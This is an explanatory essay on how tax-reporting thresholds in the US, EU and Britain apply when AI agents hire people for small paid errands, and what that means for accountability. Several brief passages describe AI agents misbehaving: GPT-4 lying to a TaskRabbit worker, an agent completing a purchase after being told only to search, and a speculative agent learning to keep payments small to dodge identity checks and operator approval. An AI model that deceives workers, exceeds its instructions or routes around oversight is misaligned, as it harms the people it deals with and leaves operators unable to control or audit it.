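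Suppose an American photographer takes 40 pictures in a year for the map company, earning $1,000, and spends $200 on bus fares. Anyone with at least $400 in net self-employment earnings must file a federal tax return (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2021*, 2023). The photographer netted $800, so they must file, and they owe about $113 in self-employment tax, possibly with income tax on top. The company doesn't have to report the $1,000 because it is below the 2026 reporting threshold. Both sides' bank statements show all 40 payments, but the IRS won't see the statements unless it asks for them.

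### Who has to report in the United States

The duty to report falls first on the payer. According to a 2026 document in the Federal Register, people "engaged in a trade or business" must file a return when their payments to someone reach a set amount. This threshold was $600 through 2025, is $2,000 for 2026, and will rise with inflation from 2027. At $25 a picture, the map company reaches it with the 80th picture it buys from the same photographer in a year. Under the old threshold, it would have done so with the 24th.

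According to the IRS's *10 or more returns*, people who are not in a trade or business don't have to report payments, and businesses generally don't have to report payments to incorporated companies. The reporting duty therefore covers the map company but not someone whose agent buys a picture of their childhood home for sentimental reasons.

The duty belongs to the business, so it makes no legal difference whether a clerk or an agent chose the photographer. But an agent may find it harder to comply. The form requires the worker's legal name and taxpayer number, and an agent that hires by username doesn't have them. The threshold also applies to the year's total, so a company with several agents has to add up what they all paid the same person.

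A payer who can't get a contractor's taxpayer number generally has to withhold part of the payment for the IRS. Congress also raised the threshold for this rule to $2,000 (Groom Law Group, 2025). Most errands pay less than that, so federal tax law gives the agent no reason to find out who the worker is.

#### When a platform handles the money

If a platform or payment app settles the payment, it is responsible for reporting it on Form 1099-K instead of the hirer, so that the IRS doesn't receive two forms for the same money. The IRS describes the businesses that must file this form as central organisations that hold accounts for many unrelated sellers, agree to settle payments by common rules, and guarantee that the seller gets paid.

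RentAHuman seems to fit this description because it holds money in escrow and pays it to workers. A classified-ad site that never handles the money does not fit it. An automated clearing house, the kind of network that carries direct deposits, does not fit it either, because it has no contract with the people receiving the money.

A platform has to report a worker's payments only if they total more than $20,000 and involve more than 200 transactions in a year. A worker paid $25 per photograph would pass that threshold only at the 801st photograph. Congress lowered the threshold to $600 in 2021, but the IRS kept delaying the change. The tax law known as the One, Big, Beautiful Bill then restored the old threshold retroactively (IRS, 2025). Platforms can still choose to report smaller amounts.

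Card payments have no minimum reporting threshold. If the photographer accepts cards directly, as a shop does, the business that processes the payments has to report all of them.

Here is how the same $1,000 of work for the map company looks under the federal rules for 2026:

| How the money arrives | Taxable? | Required federal report | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer from the company | Yes | None, because the total is below $2,000 | Bank statements and the company's accounts |
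| Platform that settles payments | Yes | None, because the total is below $20,000 | The platform's records and bank statements |
| Card payment that the photographer accepts directly | Yes | Yes, from the card processor | The processor's records and bank statements |
| Cryptocurrency sent between private wallets | Yes | None, because the total is below $2,000 | The company's accounts and a public ledger without names |

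All four routes leave enough evidence for an auditor to reconstruct much of the photographer's income. But the IRS first needs a reason to audit the photographer, and for three of the four routes it receives no form that would provide one.

#### Lower thresholds in some states

Several states require platforms to report more payments than federal law does. Since 2017, Massachusetts has required reports once payments reach $600, regardless of the number of transactions. According to a Massachusetts Legislature document, the state wanted to improve tax compliance, mainly among individuals who sell goods and services through platforms.

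Sovos, which sells tax-reporting software, has listed Arkansas, Illinois, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, New Jersey, Vermont, Virginia and Washington, D.C. as other places with thresholds below the federal one. California's lower threshold applies only to drivers who work through apps, according to Garin and colleagues. A platform would have to report a Massachusetts photographer who was paid for 24 pictures at $25 each, while a photographer in a neighboring state that follows the federal rule could be paid for 800 without a report.

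### Platform reporting in Europe and Britain

European rules require reports on much smaller sums. Under DAC7, a 2021 EU directive, platforms have collected details about their sellers since 2023. They report these once a year to a national tax authority, which shares them with the seller's home country. Sellers include people who provide personal services, meaning time-based or task-based work done at a user's request, online or in person. Photographing a shopfront for an agent fits this definition.

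DAC7 exempts sellers of goods who make fewer than 30 sales and receive no more than €2,000 in a year, but it has no such exemption for services. If RentAHuman counts as a platform under the directive, it should report even the €9 that someone earned by walking in circles outside Porto's city hall. Being based outside the EU wouldn't exempt it, because a platform with sellers in the EU generally has to register in a member state.

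DAC7's definition of a platform excludes software that only processes payments, carries listings or advertisements, or sends users to another site. A classified-ad site where the agent and the photographer only find each other's phone numbers therefore has nothing to report. The Platform Work Directive has a similar exclusion. DAC7 also places no duty on the hirer, so it doesn't cover a photographer whom an agent finds in a messaging group and pays directly.

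Britain has applied nearly the same rules since January 2024, based on a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The British exemption also covers only goods, not services. But Britain lets people earn £1,000 a year from casual trading tax-free, so someone who earns £200 through a platform by taking photographs may owe nothing, even though the platform has to report the income. By contrast, the American photographer with $1,000 owes tax on income that nobody has to report.

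| | United States (federal) | EU and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Platform reports on services | Above $20,000 and 200 transactions | From the first payment |
| Platform reports on goods | Above $20,000 and 200 transactions | From 30 sales, or above €2,000 |
| Sites that only carry advertisements | No report, since they settle no payments | Excluded |
| Business that pays a worker directly | Reports from $2,000 | Outside the platform rules |

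### Payment in cryptocurrency

Few of RentAHuman's early listings quoted a price in cryptocurrency, but services built for agents to pay each other usually use it. Being paid in cryptocurrency doesn't change what is taxable. An American photographer who receives a coin worth $25 has $25 of income, and a business that pays contractors in cryptocurrency must report the payments once they reach $2,000, just as it would if it paid in dollars.

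The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, published in 2022, also requires companies that exchange or hold crypto for customers to identify those customers and report yearly totals of their trades and transfers. Tax authorities then share the information across borders. The EU adopted the framework through a directive called DAC8, which has applied since January 2026, and Britain's version began at the same time. Countries are due to start sharing the information in 2027, so it is too early to know how much tax authorities will learn from it.

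Suppose an agent sends $25 to the photographer's account at a European exchange. The exchange includes it in the year's total of incoming transfers, which may show that money arrived but not that it was pay for a photograph. If the money instead moves between private wallets, which the two sides control themselves, no intermediary company can report it. An exchange would become involved only if the photographer later sold the coins there.

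Tax authorities can still get some information about payments to private wallets. Under the OECD framework, companies have to report the total value that customers send to wallets not known to belong to another such company. Most blockchains are also public, so an authority that learns which address belongs to the photographer can look up earlier payments to it.

The American equivalent, Form 1099-DA, covers sales of digital assets through brokers. TAB Service, a company that handles tax forms, explains that for 2026 brokers must report both what the customer paid for certain assets and what the customer sold them for. This helps the IRS tax investors but doesn't reveal much about pay. If the photographer moves a coin from a private wallet to an exchange and sells it for $26, the IRS sees a $26 sale. It can't tell that $25 was pay and $1 was profit from a rise in price, because the broker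 doesn't know how the photographer got the coin.

In April 2025, Congress repealed a rule that would have extended the form to some exchanges that never hold their customers' assets.

### Whether visibility changes what people declare

These rules assume that people declare more of their income when someone else also reports it. The best-known evidence comes from a Danish study, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which used a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters warning that they might be audited.

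In a Danish tax audit experiment, evasion was close to zero on income that a third party also reported. NBER's summary of the study, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, gives rates between 0.2% and 0.9% for these kinds of income. People evaded tax on a substantial share of the income that only they reported. Audits and warning letters made people declare more of this income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little evasion to prevent. Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes pay mostly because cheating is difficult, and less because they are unwilling to cheat.

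The experiment randomised audits and letters but not third-party reporting, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between self-employed people and employees that affect how honestly they declare income. Auditors can also miss income that leaves little trace, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. Still, the gap is so large that differences in character are unlikely to explain all of it.

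#### The American tax gap

American audits show a similar pattern. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) compares how much income people misreport at different levels of visibility:

- 1% of wages, which employers report and from which they also withhold tax.
- 6% of income with substantial reporting but no withholding, such as interest and pensions.
- 55% of income with little or no reporting, a group that includes the profits of most self-employed people.

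The 55% is the net amount misreported as a share of the amount that people should have reported, not the share of self-employed people who cheat. For the self-employed, it concerns profit rather than sales. If a photographer earns $1,000, has $600 in real costs and declares a profit of $180 instead of $400, the misreporting is 55%. The photographer could have left out $220 of pay or claimed $220 too much in expenses, and a form reporting their pay wouldn't reveal the excess expenses. Some of the misreporting may also be honest error.

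The IRS projects that income with little or no reporting accounts for $179 billion of the $696 billion in tax that Americans failed to pay voluntarily and on time for 2022. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that most of the calculation assumes people behaved as they did in 2014–2016, so the figures are less current than they look. The projections also leave out illegal activities and don't fully capture digital assets.

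The IRS was due to publish new tax gap estimates in autumn 2025. Johnson argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the delay makes it harder to judge recent changes in the law. Johnson used to run this research at the IRS and naturally values it, while the agency's current chief executive has questioned its usefulness. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported on 17 November 2026 that the update still hadn't appeared. (The $606 billion is the tax still unpaid after late payments and enforcement.) So there is no official estimate of how the higher thresholds have affected compliance.

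#### Gig workers on either side of a border

The most relevant study for people who do errands examines the effects of a change in the reporting threshold. Until 2016, most big platforms sent a 1099-K to every worker. In 2017, several began to report only workers above the $20,000 threshold, except in places such as Massachusetts, where state law now required reports starting at $600. Workers on both sides of the state border used the same apps and served much the same customers, but only those in Massachusetts kept getting forms for small amounts.

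Garin and colleagues used tax records from 2014 to 2018 to follow platform workers who lived within 15 miles of the border and had less than $20,000 on a federal 1099-K in 2016. They compared how the two sides changed after 2016:

| Effect of living on the Massachusetts side | Average change |
|---|---|
| Chance of receiving a 1099-K | Up 20 percentage points |
| Chance of filing the schedule for business income | Up 1.4 percentage points |
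| Income declared before expenses | Up about $700 |
| Profit declared after expenses | Up $420 |

For each extra dollar that a platform reported, workers declared 28 cents more in income and 17 cents more in profit. This effect is much smaller than the 55% misreporting rate might suggest. Many experienced workers probably kept declaring their income without a form. Workers who did get a form also claimed more expenses, which may be genuine, since platform workers' expenses are typically 40% to 60% of their receipts.

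Newcomers might respond more strongly because they have never received a form showing them that the income is taxable. Garin and colleagues studied everyone near the border who was working in 2016. They estimated that, of the people who got a platform form only because of the state law, more than three-quarters filed the business schedule as a result. This seems too high. Filing rose by about 0.4 percentage points, roughly the same as the increase in people with platform forms, but the law also produced forms for other sellers and small businesses. The share of people with any kind of 1099-K rose by 2 points, which would mean that about one extra form in five led to a filing.

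Garin and colleagues also estimated how much profit went undeclared nationwide because of the federal threshold. They calculated that 770,000 platform workers, nearly a third of the total, were missing from federal forms in 2018. Multiplying this number by the $420 rise in declared profit gives $323 million.

That figure is probably too low. The $420 is an average over all the workers on the Massachusetts side, but only about one in five of them received a form they wouldn't otherwise have had. The increase per extra form is therefore closer to $2,100, and multiplying that by 770,000 gives about $1.6 billion. Even so, a 25% tax on $1.6 billion would be $400 million, about 0.2% of the $179 billion that the IRS attributes to income with little or no reporting. Most of the $179 billion must come from people who don't work through platforms, or from misreported expenses and income that a 1099-K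 wouldn't correct.

More than 90% of the platform workers in the data worked in transport, so the study is better evidence about driving than about errands. Getting a form from a platform doesn't make everyone file the business schedule. Nationally, just under 70% of people with such a form filed the schedule in 2018 and about 60% did in 2020, though some of the others may have had too little profit to need to.

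### The debate over thresholds

Supporters of low thresholds argue that people who do the same work should face the same scrutiny. Hunter, in *Lower 1099-K Threshold Would Put Gig Workers on More-Equal Footing*, called the difference between the $600 contractor threshold and the $20,000 platform threshold a reporting gap of $19,400. The contractor threshold has since risen to $2,000, but the gap is still $18,000. It is hard to see why a photographer who earns $5,000 by bank transfer from one company should appear on a federal form when one who earns the same amount through a payment platform may not.

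Lower thresholds can also raise money, though perhaps less than states hope. Sovos' *Lower 1099-K Reporting Thresholds Rake in Money for States* reports that Massachusetts expected an extra $20 million from lowering its threshold and Vermont $1.5 million. At the Massachusetts income tax rate of about 5%, raising $20 million would require $400 million in newly declared income, which is more than Garin and colleagues estimated for gig workers nationwide. The Massachusetts law also covers other sellers, but the border study found little sign of a large response from them.

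The most obvious argument for a high threshold is that it reduces paperwork. Groom Law Group welcomed the $2,000 threshold as a relief to businesses that make small payments, since they can face penalties for incorrect forms. Patriot Software's *1099 Reporting Threshold Increases from $600 to $2,000 for Tax Year 2026* adds that the old $600 limit dated from 1954 and would be worth more than $7,000 today. But software has made forms far cheaper to produce than they were in 1954, which weakens the argument from inflation.

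If each reported dollar adds 17 cents to declared profit, as in Massachusetts, and the tax rate is 25%, reporting raises about 4 cents of tax per dollar. A form for one $25 photograph would raise about $1, a form for $600 about $25, one for $2,000 about $85, and one for $20,000 about $850. If a form costs everyone involved a total of $10, reporting is worthwhile from about $235. This estimate is rough, because the $10 is a guess and the 17-cent figure is based mostly on drivers, but a form would have to cost about $850 to justify a $20,000 threshold on these grounds.

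Misleading forms are a better reason for caution. The IRS says app payments between family and friends shouldn't produce a 1099-K unless they are for goods or services, but an app can't always distinguish a $25 gift from a $25 fee. The form also shows the gross amount, before subtracting refunds, fees and the original cost of anything sold. Under a $600 threshold, someone who bought a sofa for $900 and sold it for $700 could receive a form showing $700 despite having made a loss. Bankrate quotes an accountant who calls the restored threshold "much-needed relief" for casual sellers, who are the people most likely to receive such forms.

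Reports of online payments can include money that isn't taxable income, such as the proceeds from selling a used sofa at a loss. This problem rarely arises with errands, because pay for a task such as taking a photograph is nearly always income. The European exemption for small sales of goods addresses the problem without exempting services. The United States could do something similar by keeping a high reporting threshold for second-hand goods and setting a lower one for work.

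Privacy is harder to protect by redesigning the threshold. DAC7 requires a platform to collect a worker's name, address, date of birth and usually tax number, even if the worker only ever earns €9. If the worker ignores two reminders, the platform must eventually close the account or withhold payment. A leak of those details could easily cost the worker more than the tax authority would collect from the job.

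Asking for tax details is a particular problem when the worker knows nothing about the agent hiring them. A stranger who offers $25 and asks for a Social Security number looks like an identity thief, and the photographer would be sensible to refuse. A lower reporting threshold for direct payments would make honest agents ask for these details more often, which would make the same request from a thief seem more normal. Reporting through an established platform reduces that danger, because workers can give their details once to a business they have chosen to trust, and the agent never needs to see them.

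## Whether small, scattered payments weaken accountability

An operator whose agent pays many people a little might be harder to hold to account than one whose agent pays a few people a lot. The argument goes like this:

1. Small payments often fall outside third-party reporting.
2. Third-party reports are among the few routine records that link a hirer to a worker by legal name.
3. When an agent hires without an intermediary, little else makes that link.
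4. So the smaller the sums and the more people who share them, the harder it is to find out who hired whom.

Nobody seems to have published the argument that small, scattered payments weaken accountability when AI agents hire people. The closest source is Mondaq's *Why the IRS's $20,000 Reporting Threshold Still Leaves Misclassified Workers at Risk*, a legal commentary on gig work. It argues that the high reporting threshold for platforms makes pay less transparent and helps companies hide that they are treating employees as contractors.

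The argument that small, scattered payments weaken accountability is partly right. Such payments could let a pattern of hiring go unnoticed, but they are a weaker reason to think a particular hire would be untraceable.

### How well the premises hold

Small payments do go unreported in the United States. The border study of gig workers, now published in a journal, estimates that $560 million in profit went undeclared on 2017 and 2018 returns, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Gig workers reported less profit when 1099 forms disappeared, study finds*. Workers who stopped getting forms also disappeared from the data economists use to count gig workers, although many were still doing the same work.

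In Europe, the amount matters much less than whether the job goes through a platform.

The claim that tax reports link hirers to workers is the weakest part of the argument. The American platform form, the 1099-K, lists the platform, the worker and a total, but not the customers. European platform reports also leave out the customers. If the map company's agent hires the photographer through RentAHuman, only the platform's own records can connect the company with the photographer, however much it pays. The claim does hold for direct payments, because a business that reports those has to put its own name on the form.

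Even that form isn't much help in finding a hirer. Federal law keeps tax forms confidential, with some exceptions for criminal investigations, so a burgled shopkeeper can't find out from the IRS who has been buying pictures of the shop. The worker gets a copy, which could help a photographer whose phone was broken on the job find the company. But someone hired in February 2026 could wait almost a year for it, because the filing deadline for 2026 payments is 31 January 2027, according to Paychex's *AI for Contractors and Gig Workers*.

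*Rethinking Tax Information* (2024) proposes sending contractors these forms every quarter, because their taxes are due quarterly. This would also shorten the photographer's wait to a few months, but would require up to four times as many forms.

Any other link between the two sides depends on how the money moves. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that a user has to give an agent a card or a login before it can pay anyone through a hiring platform. The police can then look for the account holder, even if the worker never learns that person's name. Cryptocurrency exchanges keep similar records of their customers. In the London arson cases, messages on a phone helped the police far more than a tax form could have. The argument that small, scattered payments weaken accountability is strongest for payments between private wallets, where a public ledger may show every transfer without naming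 anyone.

A bank record helps only if someone asks for it and knows which bank to ask. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that up to 70% of drivers may use debit cards provided by the platforms. Pay that goes to those cards doesn't show up in the bank data that researchers study. The card company has a record of it, but someone checking only the driver's ordinary account would miss it.

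Police who are investigating a burglary and have a photographer's name can trace a $25 bank transfer back to whoever sent it. Without a burglary or a complaint, nobody has a reason to investigate, even if a thousand payments go unreported.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose the map company buys 1,000 photographs in a year at $25 each, for a total of $25,000. One American worker could take them all, at about four every working day, or 100 workers could take ten photographs and earn $250 each. The agent might hire them on a platform that settles payments and publishes ratings, or it might hire them in messaging groups and have the company pay by bank transfer.

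| | One worker, platform | 100 workers, platform | One worker, messaging group | 100 workers, messaging groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required federal report | Yes, naming the platform and the worker | None | Yes, naming the company and the worker | None |
| Ratings of workers | Up to 1,000 on one profile | Up to 10 on each profile | Perhaps the agent's private notes | Perhaps the agent's private notes |
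| Ratings of the hirer | From one person | From up to 100 people | Whatever one person posts | Whatever 100 people post in different places |
| Payment records | Company, platform and one worker's bank | Company, platform and 100 workers' banks | Company and one worker's bank | Company and 100 workers' banks |

Splitting the work removes the federal report in both channels, though a European platform would report all 100 workers. The company's own record still shows $25,000 going out in every case, and the company has a good reason to keep that record. Deducting the $25,000 from its taxable profit saves it $5,250 at the 21% federal corporate rate, but it may lose the deduction if it can't show what it paid for.

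An operator with something to hide might give up the deduction. It would probably also not file the form even if it hired only one worker, since the operator must file it for direct payments. Outside a platform, then, splitting the work most affects reports from operators who obey the rules, and they are the easiest to find anyway.

Platforms may also know less about each person when many people share the work. Taskrabbit's *Stripe Identity Verification* says that its payment company can ask for further proof of identity when someone's earnings reach a threshold, or when it prepares tax documents. A worker who earns $25,000 seems much more likely to face such a check than one who earns $250. For direct hiring, Paychex tells businesses to collect a tax form from every contractor before work starts. This is sensible because nobody knows in January who will have passed $2,000 by December. However,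 an agent that hires by username may never ask for the form.

Some of the payments missing from tax forms would not incur self-employment tax anyway. A single worker who earned the $25,000 and had no expenses would owe about $3,500 in that tax. Each of the 100 workers would earn less than the $400 at which it begins, so those with no other self-employment income would owe none, though they might still owe income tax.

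More workers also means more people who might complain. Suppose the company cheats everyone, and each worker independently has a 5% chance of saying so in public. The chance that anybody hears about it rises from 5% with one worker to over 99% with 100. Some workers do go public, as Reece Rogers did about RentAHuman in an account retold in Futurism's *Boss Moves*. But Rogers writes for WIRED, and an ordinary photographer's complaint may never leave one messaging group. If the agent used several names, even 100 complaints might look like 100 separate disputes.

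### What scattering does to reputation

Reputation works when people deal repeatedly under one name, but payments attract the least attention when each person receives only a few. An agent that gives many people a few jobs each therefore loses much of what would motivate them to do the work when there is no contract.

Suppose the agent pays for each photograph up front, catches half of all fakes, and never rehires anyone it catches. Each worker knows how many jobs are left, and no other hirer sees the worker's record. As before, an honest photograph leaves the worker $10 better off, and a fake leaves them better off by the full $25.

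On the last job, the worker has no future pay to lose, so faking pays. On the job before it, a worker who fakes has an even chance of getting caught and losing the last $25. That expected loss of $12.50 is less than the $15 gained by faking, so faking pays there too. With two jobs still to come, the worker can expect $37.50 from them ($25 from faking the first, and an even chance of another $25). Faking now would risk half of that on average, or $18.75, which is more than the $15 gain, so the worker does better to stay honest on this job.

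| Workers | Jobs each | Photographs that are worth faking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | The last 2 |
| 100 | 10 | The last 2 from each worker, so up to 200 |
| 1,000 | 1 | All 1,000 |

A shared record changes these numbers. On a platform, other hirers can see a worker's ratings, so the tenth job for the map company needn't be the last one that matters, as it may well be in a messaging group. Scattering payments therefore hurts the agent most in the channel where it leaves the fewest records.

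Agents may not be inclined to scatter their dealings. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which 25 AI agents hired one another. A hirer had to pay half of the agreed price and could decide, after seeing the work, how much of the rest to pay. The market kept a record of how each agent had paid and been paid. The agents formed reciprocal trading relationships without being told to. However, some repetition is almost inevitable in a market of 25, and no humans took part, so this is only weak evidence of how an agent would treat photographers.

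An agent can hire 1,000 people once each under a single name and build an excellent record as a payer, while no worker comes near a reporting threshold. It loses that record only if it also changes names. One account on RentAHuman posted 20 listings under three display names, which Mehta and Deshkumar think may have been a way to make the listings harder to connect.

A mapping business that needs good pictures every week has a commercial reason to keep using the same name and hiring the same photographers, while a burglar who needs only one picture does not.

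### Who would want the sums kept small

There appears to be no documented case of an agent keeping payments small to avoid tax scrutiny. None of the six classes of abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman concerns tax.

The data do contain scattered payments, though. Some listings offered hundreds of places at very low prices, such as 500 places at $1 each, which would spread $500 over 500 people. The hirers wanted social media followers, and each person can usually provide only one follow. Someone who saw only the payments could easily have suspected a tax motive.

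The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because outsiders can see the amount of a payment but not the reason for it. An agent's logs might show the reason, as GPT-4's written reasoning did when it lied to a TaskRabbit worker, but only if the operator kept the logs and somebody read them.

Most small jobs have an obvious innocent explanation. A photograph of a shop isn't worth much more than $25, and photographing 1,000 shops in different towns takes many people. RentAHuman promises applicants "near the spot". In February, 37.5% of its listings paid less than $10, and its founder told Pérez Colomé that the jobs are basic because the site is concentrating on tasks anyone can do. Garin and colleagues found that around 85% of American platform workers use the work to supplement a wage. Outside transport and delivery, most gross under $5,000 a year. If a tax authority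 treated low totals as suspicious, it would suspect most people who do errands for pay.

Where somebody does have a motive, it depends on who they are.

A worker may hope not to declare the money. The share of platform workers with a tax form who also filed self-employment income fell to 55% by 2023, according to the same 2026 study. This doesn't necessarily mean more people were hiding income, because many of the newcomers had probably never been self-employed before.

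Other workers have a reason to declare more income, because some American tax credits rise with earnings at low incomes. The number of people who declare self-employment income without having received any tax form has grown. An article by Craig White and Matias Sokolowski, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Tax Noncompliance and the Gig Economy* (2026), treats misreporting as a problem for both revenue and programs run through the tax code.

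An operator may want to avoid paperwork, keep its plans private, hide a crime or avoid becoming an employer. Mondaq's concern is the last of these, but it doesn't fit the 100 photographers very well. Someone who takes ten pictures a year for a company isn't much like its employee, so the missing form doesn't conceal an employment relationship. A single photographer who takes all 1,000 has a better claim to be an employee, but in that case the company has to file a form.

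The agent owes no tax, so it has no obvious motive of its own to keep payments small, but it could learn to do so by trial and error. An agent told to get pictures quickly might find that larger payments trigger an identity check or need its operator's approval, and settle on small ones because they go through. Mona, the agent running the café in Stockholm, was able to apply for its outdoor seating permit because the police website didn't require an electronic ID. An agent that learned to prefer small payments would leave fewer reports without considering tax, and its operator might not notice. This is speculation, but it is more plausible than an agent setting out to deceive the IRS.

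### Tying payments to operators

One remedy would require operators to report every payment their agents make to people, though hidden operators would ignore the requirement. The map company, for example, would have to list all 100 photographers, including those it found in messaging groups, whom the platform rules don't cover.

It would also be hard to say which payments count, since a human may pay for a booking even when an agent chose the worker. The same $25 job would need a report or not depending on who made the payment, which would be odd. A reporting duty on all businesses that hire people for errands would be easier to defend, though it would cover many firms that don't use agents.

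A lighter version might have the company report only its yearly total and the number of people it paid, and keep their names in case of an inquiry. Officials would then see that $25,000 had gone to 100 people, and the photographers wouldn't have to give a Social Security number to a stranger for a $25 job. But these reports would do little to help the IRS check any one worker's return.

#### Registering agents that pay

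Another possibility is to register agents with the banks and card companies that carry their payments. A bank already knows who holds the account, but it often can't tell whether that person authorised a particular purchase.

Fortune (2026) describes how this goes wrong in online shopping. A user gives an agent standing access to a shop's website, then weeks later tells it to search but not to buy. The shop never receives this instruction, so it accepts the agent's valid access token and completes the sale. Fortune argues that accountability requires, among other things, a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent at a specific time, and the task.

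Such a link would show that the map company's agent paid for the photograph, under instructions that the company could be asked to produce. It would help a burgled shopkeeper much more than a tax form, because it would work for a single $25 payment, exist from the first day and identify the hirer even if a platform had handled the money. The police would need a legal way to obtain it, and the bank would otherwise need to keep it private. It wouldn't cover payments between private wallets, and if an operator used a stolen or borrowed account, it would still lead investigators to the wrong person.

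#### Lower thresholds

Lowering the reporting thresholds is the most familiar remedy and probably the least suited to this problem. Even a $600 threshold would miss someone who earned $250. A threshold low enough to include all 100 photographers would produce 100 forms. Using the earlier rough estimates of $10 a form and about 4 cents of extra tax per reported dollar, those forms would cost $1,000 and raise a little over $1,000. If the agent had hired through a platform, none of the forms would name the map company.

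The Tax Foundation, a research group, and National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Can Untangle 1099-K Confusion* also point to the burden of the extra paperwork.

The best argument for more forms is that workers need them. Economic Security Project's *Removing Barriers* points out that many contractors never receive a basic statement of what they earned, which makes an honest tax return harder to fill in. But a platform could send workers a yearly total without sending the IRS anything. That would help workers who want to file correctly, but it wouldn't help the IRS check those who don't.

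#### Lawful workers and less visible channels

Any rule that makes more people identify themselves will also turn some of them away. The lawyer writing in JURIST, who couldn't see RentAHuman's listings from Iran, argues that compliance software tends to block far more than sanctions law requires because it treats nationality as a risk without assessing the transaction. Banks that had to register agents that make payments might be just as cautious and refuse small operators with unusual paperwork. Photographers without a tax number or a standard ID could lose work they are legally allowed to do.

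Others might leave platforms by choice. European platforms have to report errands that would go unreported in a messaging group, and each extra duty on platforms widens this difference. In about 6% of RentAHuman's early listings, contact or payment already moved off the site, though there is no sign that tax was the reason. Nobody has measured how much this share would grow if the site required a tax number before every $25 job.

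The people who left would lose escrow and dispute rulings, and there would be no platform records connecting the hirer with the worker. A duty attached to the bank or card payment is less likely to drive people off platforms, because it applies wherever the agent and the photographer met. It could still push some of them towards private wallets, where even a bank couldn't identify the payer.
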